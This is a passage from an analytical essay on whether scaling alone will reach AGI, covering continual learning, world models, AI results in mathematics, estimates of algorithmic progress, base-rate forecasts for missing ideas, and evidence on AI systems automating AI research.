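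The result has limits. The people were ordinary volunteers, whereas OpenAI could have trained Astra on the public games and many others like them. A model can't memorise the test games because they are unpublished, but it can still practise on similar ones. The games are also fully predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI has not explained how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods. Still, it is no longer believable that models need thousands of times more experience than people to learn any new rule.

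### Learning after training

An employee who makes a mistake on Monday usually avoids it on Friday, and is much better at the job after six months. Current models don't improve this way because developers freeze the weights before release. Updating the weights continually is risky because training on narrow new material tends to damage older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

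Hendrycks and colleagues tested this ability with tasks such as naming someone the user had introduced the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part. This is partly because the researchers chose not to count the workarounds developers use, such as letting models reread long histories or search saved documents. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the weakness without removing it.

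The computation needed for rereading grows faster than the length of the job. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the model rereads everything before each step. A hundred steps then involve reading about 5 million tokens, and a thousand steps about 500 million, so ten times as many steps require a hundred times as much reading. Developers can store some of the intermediate calculations, but each new token still has to draw on all the earlier tokens. They can also compress the history, but that risks losing a detail the model later needs. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

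Dwarkesh Patel considers this the main obstacle to AGI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away, and the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough, because people learn such things by trying, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel had found that models could do something similar within a session but lost what they had learned when it ended. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

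The strongest reply is that a model may not need to learn on the job if its developer has already trained it for the job. A developer can gather experience from millions of sessions, far more than any human employee could learn from, and use it to improve the next version for every customer. Patel answered later in 2025 that people don't need special training for each piece of software they use, so AI companies' spending on such training for their models suggests they don't expect models to learn by themselves soon. He is right that training models in advance is a clumsy substitute for learning on the job, and it can't supply knowledge that only one firm has. It might still be enough for AI to transform research, where much of the important knowledge is written down.

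The evidence from 2026 favours the workarounds for projects that last days. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory tools added over 35 points. According to OpenAI figures that Willison quotes, the AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If the work was spread evenly over 10,000 agents, each produced 13 million tokens, far more than the roughly one million that leading models of 2025 could hold in a prompt. The agents must therefore have preserved their progress through messages, notes or summaries.

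Four days is much less than the months over which an employee improves, and mathematics is unusually easy to write down. If longer jobs need changes to the weights, the remedy may be close to existing methods. Khoja and Hiscott quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in August 2025 that developers might train a model specifically to learn from its context, or even update its weights while it works. It isn't clear whether the harder jobs require only nightly retraining or durable learning from a single experience.

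### Video and the physical world

Children learn how objects fall, break and block each other by watching and handling them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs to learn the same way, by building a "world model" that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model.

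The standard recipe doesn't transfer easily to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about a hundred thousand. Video has far too many possible next frames to do this, and most of the differences between them, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, are unpredictable and unimportant. A system that tries to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details. LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract summary of the next frame. In 2025, his team at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in laboratories it had not seen before.

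Khoja and Hiscott's evidence on existing models is mixed. On IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, scores rose from 43.8 percent for GPT-4o to 70.8 percent for GPT-5, while people average 88.9 percent. On a visual IQ test, models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the problems as text, and the best models then outscored most people. This suggests that the models mainly had difficulty seeing the patterns, and much less difficulty reasoning about them.

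The best reply to LeCun is that models have already learned more physics from text than he expected. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4, released the next year, could answer such questions. LeCun could fairly respond that describing a movement isn't the same as controlling one. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, he still regarded language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

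Simulation is the usual workaround for physical skills, because a simulated robot can practise faster than a real one without breaking anything. It works best for rigid objects and predictable forces. Cloth, liquids and soft tissue are harder to simulate accurately, so a robot can learn habits that fail in the real world. These limits are a good reason to doubt that current methods will soon automate all physical work, but a weaker reason to doubt transformative AI. AI could greatly speed up science while people carried out the experiments, although the experiments might then limit the pace.

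### Originating new concepts

A new concept changes how people think about a subject, as the idea of a probability distribution did. The recipe seems poorly suited to producing new concepts, which is the ability Benson-Tilsen thinks matters most. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have already written, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a machine can check. A machine can check whether a proof is correct, but there is no automatic check for whether a definition will be useful to mathematicians in twenty years.

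In late 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why there was no example of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field, even after generating trillions of tokens. Mathematics has since become the best place to look for such examples.

When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent in September 2026. The two problem sets differ slightly because Epoch made corrections in June after finding errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath. The improvement is far too large for those corrections to explain, but the problems have known answers, so they test skill more than originality.

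Open problems are better evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI and Harmonic announced that their systems had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but according to TechSpot some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work. The reaction was stronger when an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem that Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes one mathematician who praised its "ingenious ideas" and another, Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried the problem himself and failed.

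On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found that the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Specifically, they proved statements C and D of the official problem, which allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean and does not intend to claim the prize. Lean can check that the proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem.

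The result is more impressive as mathematics than as evidence of originality. According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had learned of his recent progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI presents the proof as its model's work, and says it began the effort when it heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The outcome of this dispute over credit would change how much of the strategy was new, but not whether the proof is correct. Human mathematicians also solve most problems by extending someone else's method.

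On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. They are only a day old, so nobody can yet know which contain ideas that other mathematicians will use.

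These results refute the claim that language models can't produce anything both correct and new. In a July 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, the mathematician Daniel Litt named long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and scarce training data as likely obstacles to independent research in mathematics. He said some might be overcome soon, and these results show that several have been for well-defined problems.

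The results are much weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely and OpenAI chose it. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt observed that models approach problems in far fewer ways than human mathematicians do, and that different models tend to solve the same problems. Running thousands of agents partly compensates, since only one has to find a promising route, but it can't help if none of them would ever generate the right idea. The best evidence that a model had formed a new concept would be a definition that it introduced without being asked and that mathematicians then adopted, which might take years to become clear.

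### How one sceptic's predictions have done

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. Ruthenis listed many specific expectations, so readers can check a careful argument for a barrier against eighteen months of developments.

His clearest mistake was about agents. He thought language models had not improved since GPT-3.5 at staying on target over long tasks, and that software agents would break down once a program became complex enough. By 2026, AI systems were translating programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. He also predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in particular environments, but that they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside them. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count strongly against this, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on very similar games.

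His forecast for larger models looks wrong too, although it is harder to grade. He expected GPT-5 to improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and the same pattern to continue through GPT-6, with "meaningless benchmark jumps". Epoch AI's measure of capabilities has kept rising at about the same rate. But he was imagining models with hundreds or thousands of times more pretraining, and OpenAI didn't build the models with those names that way. He also called the benchmark gains meaningless in advance, which makes his prediction very difficult to refute.

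Ruthenis was wrong about mathematics in both directions. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but the best ones still failed most of its problems then. He also doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being "solved", and that reports of AI systems producing innovations would hold up. The January Erdős result fits his description of such reports, but a machine-checked proof about Navier–Stokes does not, even if people supplied the method. He had added that solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. It hasn't been solved, but it is much closer than he expected, so by his own reasoning the rest of the case is now weaker.

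Ruthenis's most important prediction, still unresolved, is that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to verify. The most impressive results of 2026 are in such areas: mathematics, programming and games. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster who graded his own predictions found mathematics "clearly well ahead" of them but logistics and video only roughly on track. This fits Ruthenis's view, though a milder explanation is that companies have put most of their effort into work they can check.

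Readers asked Ruthenis what would change his mind. One test on his list was whether a model could play a game such as Pokémon competently without special training. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but does not say what the model was trained on. One commenter complained that every item on the list amounted to AGI. Another defended the list, because critics have often picked a task that seemed to need general intelligence but that a narrow program then did, as happened with chess. With tests this demanding, however, Ruthenis might not change his mind until AGI has nearly arrived.

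### Telling a barrier from a temporary weakness

Someone who meets a new claim that AI "fundamentally can't" do something can ask three questions.

1. Does the error shrink with scale? Ideally, a developer would test small and large models built with the same recipe. Outsiders usually have to compare successive releases, which mixes scale with new methods. On SPACE, the gap between models and people fell from 45 points to 18 in about fifteen months, so spatial reasoning doesn't look like a barrier. The near-chance scores on IntPhys 2 are harder to interpret, because a model can improve for some time before a test that difficult registers it. ARC-AGI-1 is a warning against deciding too early. Four years of scaling raised its scores by only five points, and then a change in training and more computation per answer solved most of it.

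2. Does it survive new test items? A success that disappears when somebody rewords the questions was probably memorised. A failure can be misleading in the same way. One engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse, which points to a problem with perception. Entirely new formats are a stricter test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37 percent on the first release of ARC-AGI-3, so the skill had not carried over. However, models took about five years to do well on the first test, under a year on the second and six months on the third. If they start doing well on new formats from the first day, before developers can train for them, the case for a general barrier to learning new rules will be very weak.

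3. Does a workaround generalise? A workaround removes the need for a new idea only if it keeps working when tasks become longer and less tidy, at a cost that people will pay. Notes and compressed histories pass this test for games and for mathematical projects lasting a few days. For longer work, someone could give an agent an ordinary office job for three months, with the same memory tools and no retraining, and compare its improvement with that of a new employee. If it stops improving after the first week while the employee keeps getting better, and larger models do no better, then learning after training probably does need a new idea.

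## Estimating how long a missing idea would take to find

If learning on the job or forming new concepts does require a fundamental advance, the forecast depends on how soon researchers find it. A discovery in 2029 would hardly delay transformative AI, but one in 2060 would delay it considerably. Forecasters can't tell directly when an idea will be found, so they usually start from how often such ideas have appeared before and how much they contributed.

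### How much progress came from ideas

Economists often measure technological progress as the growth left over after accounting for extra workers and machines. AI researchers similarly measure how much models have improved, work out how much of that improvement the extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to better algorithms. The usual version treats capability as training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

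Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, comparing how well about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann's formula and assumed that better algorithms make a model perform as though it had more parameters and data. N parameters in year Y count as N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. They adjusted data in the same way. The fit suggested that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

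From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. The compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so algorithms supplied about 42 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. By this measure, algorithms account for only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in prediction, and scale accounts for the rest.

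Other fields give broadly similar results. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that better algorithms doubled the effective compute for image recognition every nine months, though the interval runs from under four to over 25 months. A 2013 review by Katja Grace found that in older fields such as chess and physics simulation, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats Grace's warning that these figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure the problems where progress is fast.

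The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues never observed a saving of that size between two real models. Developers also adopted new algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. One critic thinks correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

### An idea that pays off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together cut it about eightfold, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted nearly 22-fold.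 Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

A transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM grows with scale if the transformer has the larger scaling exponent. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−a for transformers and C^−b for LSTMs, where a is larger than b. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(a/b − 1). If a is 20 percent larger than b, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

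Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their own curves to estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. By 2023, Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data added another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the 2023 gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer accounts for 72 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

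This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that most efficiency gains came from many small changes. Gundlach's team has the more direct evidence, but none of its models had more than 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 figure considerably, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. The team also ran no experiments on training data, so it could have missed many small improvements there. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the 72 percent figure is much less certain.

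If the advantage does grow, progress cannot be cleanly divided between ideas and scale. Between 2017 and 2023, the transformer's estimated advantage rose from 77-fold to 352-fold because developers spent more on an idea they already had. The leftover method counts that rise as algorithmic progress. Measured against LSTMs, frontier models would appear to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency as compute grows, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same models would show no gain against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster could therefore see rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody had a new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the usual model is wrong for this reason, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them.

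Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI estimate of about sixfold a year, compared with just under threefold in the 2024 study. The newer estimate used benchmark scores, so it probably includes gains from training after pretraining, which tests of text prediction miss. Gundlach and colleagues cite another Epoch estimate, that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute, though each answer then takes more compute. Their own accounting stops at 2023, so it leaves this out. Training on checkable problems may be a second large idea whose value depends on scale, but nobody has yet measured that dependence as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

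### Counting the advances since 2012

Researchers have no agreed list of fundamental advances. The table lists eight from between autumn 2012 and October 2026 that a forecaster might count, each with the best reason for leaving it out.

| Advance | Year | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep image-recognition networks trained on graphics chips (AlexNet) | 2012 | Similar networks were reading handwritten digits in 1989 |
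| Attention | 2014 | It began as an addition to recurrent networks |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip layers | 2015 | They make deep networks easier to train, but the networks learn in the same way |
| Transformer | 2017 | Attention already existed |
| Pretraining on general text, then adapting the model to tasks | 2018 | Predicting the next word was already a standard task |
| Language models trained on human feedback | 2022 | The method dates from 2017 and mostly brings out existing abilities |
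| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | It changes the prompt and leaves the model alone |
| Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards | 2024 | An automatic check replaces the reward model |

A strict forecaster might count only the transformer, which gives one advance in fourteen years. Adding attention, pretraining, human feedback and verifiable rewards makes five, or about one every three years. That rate is close to Kokotajlo's view that shifts of the necessary size happen several times a decade. Counting all eight advances gives one every 21 months.

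A forecaster should use the same rule for what counts as an advance when estimating how often advances occur and when deciding whether AI needs another. Under the loose rule, which includes smaller advances, AI will very probably need one, but researchers find them every few years. Under the strict rule, which counts only large advances, AI is less likely to need one, but finding it would take a long time. A sceptic is inconsistent if they use the loose rule to argue that scaling will fail and then the strict rate to argue that AGI is far away. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating verifiable rewards as routine engineering and then citing them as proof that researchers produce breakthroughs on demand.

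### Setting a rate when nothing has succeeded yet

Benson-Tilsen's examples of significant ideas, such as universal computation and gradient descent, are all much older than 2012. Someone who applied his standard might count no advances in the fourteen years since then, and so estimate a rate of zero. That can't be right, because it would mean that no such idea could ever arrive.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) dealt with the same problem for AGI as a whole, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He started with Laplace's rule that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1957 to 2020 was a failed trial, the chance of AGI was 1/66 in 2021 and about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

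However, Laplace's rule gives absurd results in a field's first years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under the rule, attendees of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually seen as the start of AI research, should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first year separately. If that chance is 1/X, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(X + n), and the chance of success within the next k years is k/(X + n + k − 1).

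He favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based this on how long comparable developments had taken, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and inventions that transformed work and society. With X = 300 and n = 64, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

Davidson also defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, rather than as a calendar year, which raised the probability of AGI by 2036 to 8 percent. Defining it as a percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems raised the probability to 15 percent. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. Combining these versions, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1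 to 18 percent.

These numbers are low, but Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence. He imagined someone who had lived in isolation since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Six more years without AGI would move that person's yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, no matter how much language models had improved. Anyone who has followed the last six years should therefore move a long way from his 8 percent.

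The method seems more useful for a single stubborn problem, such as catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989 and still can't prevent in general. Suppose a forecaster in 1989 had given a one in twenty chance of solving it in the first year. After 37 years without a solution, the chance of one by the end of 2040 is 14/(20 + 37 + 13), or 20 percent. A first-year chance of one in five would make it 25 percent, and one in a hundred would make it 9 percent. These figures are probably too low, because most of the work on the problem is recent and counting calendar years gives the 1990s as much weight as the 2020s. They are still a useful check on the assumption that a famous old problem will be solved at the average rate for new ideas.

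### From a rate to a waiting time

The simplest model assumes that advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that each must come before work on the next can start. If m is the rate multiplied by the number of years, the chance of at least one advance is 1 − e^(−m). The chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m), and the chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2).

If advances come once every three years on average, m is 5/3 for a five-year period. The chance of having the missing ideas within five years is then about 81 percent if AI needs one, 50 percent if it needs two and 23 percent if it needs three. Because few people can be sure of the rate, the table also gives results for one advance every fifteen years, which is close to the strict count, and for someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely.

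| Ideas needed | Within 5 years, one per 3 years | Within 5 years, one per 15 years | Within 5 years, rates equally likely | Within 14 years, one per 3 years | Within 14 years, one per 15 years | Within 14 years, rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 28% | 55% | 99% | 61% | 80% |
| Two | 50% | 4% | 27% | 95% | 24% | 59% |
| Three | 23% | 0.5% | 12% | 84% | 7% | 46% |

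About fourteen years remain until the end of 2040. Even someone quite unsure how quickly researchers find such ideas should expect them to find one missing idea by then, and should think it more likely than not that they will find two. So the claim that scaling will fail is a much better argument against transformative AI by 2031 than by 2040.

Averaging the two rates to one advance every five years would raise the probability of finding two ideas within fourteen years from 59 to 77 percent. That is too high because, if the true rate is the slow one, it stays slow for the whole period. If the two rates start out equally likely, five years without an advance raises the probability of the slow rate from 50 to 79 percent.

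### Searching in parallel

Some missing ideas may not depend on one another. For instance, different teams could find a way to retain new skills and a better way to learn from video, in either order. If each search independently has a rate of one success every three years, each has an 81 percent chance of succeeding within five years, and the chance that both do is 66 percent. That chance drops to 50 percent if the second search has to wait for the first. For three ideas, the chance is 53 percent if the searches run at the same time and 23 percent if each has to wait for the one before it.

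The improvement comes from extra effort, since two fully staffed searches need twice as many people. If the field has a fixed number of researchers, and they all move to the remaining problem once somebody solves the other, the chance of having both ideas within five years is 50 percent again. Parallel work therefore helps most when a field is growing, or when some researchers would otherwise duplicate each other's work.

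Several teams can also try rival solutions to the same problem, and only one needs to succeed. Two independent approaches that each succeed once in fifteen years on average have a 49 percent chance of producing a solution within five years, compared with 28 percent for one alone. But approaches that share a mistaken assumption tend to fail together.

### Why the past rate may mislead

A count of past advances includes only ideas that worked, and researchers found them partly because they were easier to find. Researchers have already looked for whatever is still missing, without success. On the other hand, the count may be too low for recent years, because nobody yet knows which papers from 2025 will matter. Forecasters also can't check their rates against a track record because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts.

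A larger difficulty is that many more people now work on AI than in 2012. Suppose research effort has grown by 20 percent a year and continues to do so. The next five years would then see about 1.6 times as much effort as the previous fourteen. If advances depend on effort, even the strict count of one advance would imply an 80 percent chance of another within five years, compared with 30 percent if they depend only on calendar time.

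Ideas may get harder to find at the same time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, the extra effort may only keep the rate of advances constant. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress had sped up drastically during the period they studied, even though the field grew enormously. Their data could have missed a moderate change, but the result is some reason to count by calendar years and to treat the 80 percent as an upper limit, unless AI systems begin to do much of the research.

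Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, and their effects. They expect these shifts mainly as a response to the current paradigm reaching its limits. They class continual learning and much longer working memory as less drastic "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with frontier models. They think some evolutions will be necessary for AGI.

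Researchers may not find new ideas at a constant rate if scaling stalls. While scaling works, a researcher with an unusual idea has to compete for compute with people who can promise a reliable improvement. A stall would free some of those people and some of that compute, so ideas might arrive faster. But it could also frighten investors, which would leave fewer researchers and less compute. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

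Genewein and colleagues also warn that people may recognise a paradigm shift only after someone has tried it at sufficient scale, which takes money and may mean rebuilding software and hardware designed for the old approach. In Gundlach's results, for example, the transformer's advantage was modest at the smallest scales. An even better design might do worse than today's models until it is large, so a laboratory that screens ideas with small experiments could reject it. If compute grows more slowly after 2030, researchers will have fewer chances to discover such a mistake.

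The wait therefore includes the time between having an idea and proving it at scale. Three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3, and five between the first work on training from human feedback and its use on GPT-3. With a three-year delay, only ideas found in the next two years can be in use within five. At one advance every three years, the delay lowers the chance of having one missing idea in use by then from 81 to 49 percent, and of having two from 50 to 14 percent, even if the delay applies only once. But the delay also means that the missing idea may already be in print. If someone published it in 2024 and a laboratory is about to try it on a large model, most of the wait is over, and we could not learn this by counting past advances.

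## Judging whether AI systems could find the missing ideas themselves

The waiting times so far assume that people look for new ideas at roughly their past pace. According to the argument for indirect sufficiency, AI systems will change that pace, in three steps:

1. Scaling and routine engineering make AI systems good at writing code and running experiments.
2. These systems speed up AI research.
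3. Faster research finds whatever fundamental advances are missing.

There is strong evidence that AI systems can carry out research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and within fifteen months they had saturated the test.

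But a model that reproduces a paper starts from someone else's idea. The argument is weakest where it assumes that automating the execution of research also produces new concepts. A laboratory could run a hundred times as many experiments and never try the one that matters. Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about this in 2025, when they had very little data. More data is available now, though much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems.

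### What the companies report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates the company's research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing, and a missing idea would most likely have to come from that kind of work.

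Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. Even if the ratings are accurate, they show who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 35 percent faster (1/0.74 = 1.35). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

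OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

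OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This supports the view that agents execute and people decide, but less strongly than it seems to, because deciding what to do takes far fewer words than writing the code to do it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes itself as being on a similar path, with efficiency growing and people keeping control of the direction.

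Estimates of the overall productivity gain vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and another in which Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. It describes the second figure as very likely too high. METR also doubts such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, because its own research found that people have difficulty giving calibrated answers. Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but people still have to review the code, and that review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

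### Agents with an open research question

The best independent test comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Most tests of AI research give an agent a score to improve, but Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions where the agent would have to decide what counts as an answer. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is being given data that no longer resembles its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

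Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

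Both authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, so the agents did not fail for lack of initial ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and settled for weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose its method after five. Reviews by other AI systems identified many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never abandoned a failing project to start again, even though both had more than half of their model budget left.

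This is discouraging for indirect sufficiency because making a fundamental advance is much harder than writing an acceptable conference paper. When an unusual idea fails its first experiment, a researcher has to work out whether the idea was bad or the experiment tested it badly, and the agents were poor at this.

The study is small, though, and its graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. The core team disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting imminent runaway self-improvement. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in that model's own software, and saw nearly the same failures, so unsuitable software is probably not the main cause of them. They could not test Anthropic's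 strongest model.

Anthropic got a more favourable result when it compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Both results could be right, because an agent can choose well among the options at one point in a project and still fail to notice that the project as a whole is not making progress.

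If the AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents to do better work by using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

### Whether faster research would keep getting faster

Some people expect much more than a useful assistant. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI, and so on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the process a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than one:

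- The growth in algorithmic efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is 1.
- The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. The estimate is 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The increase in research effort from each extra point on that index. Nobody has measured this properly.

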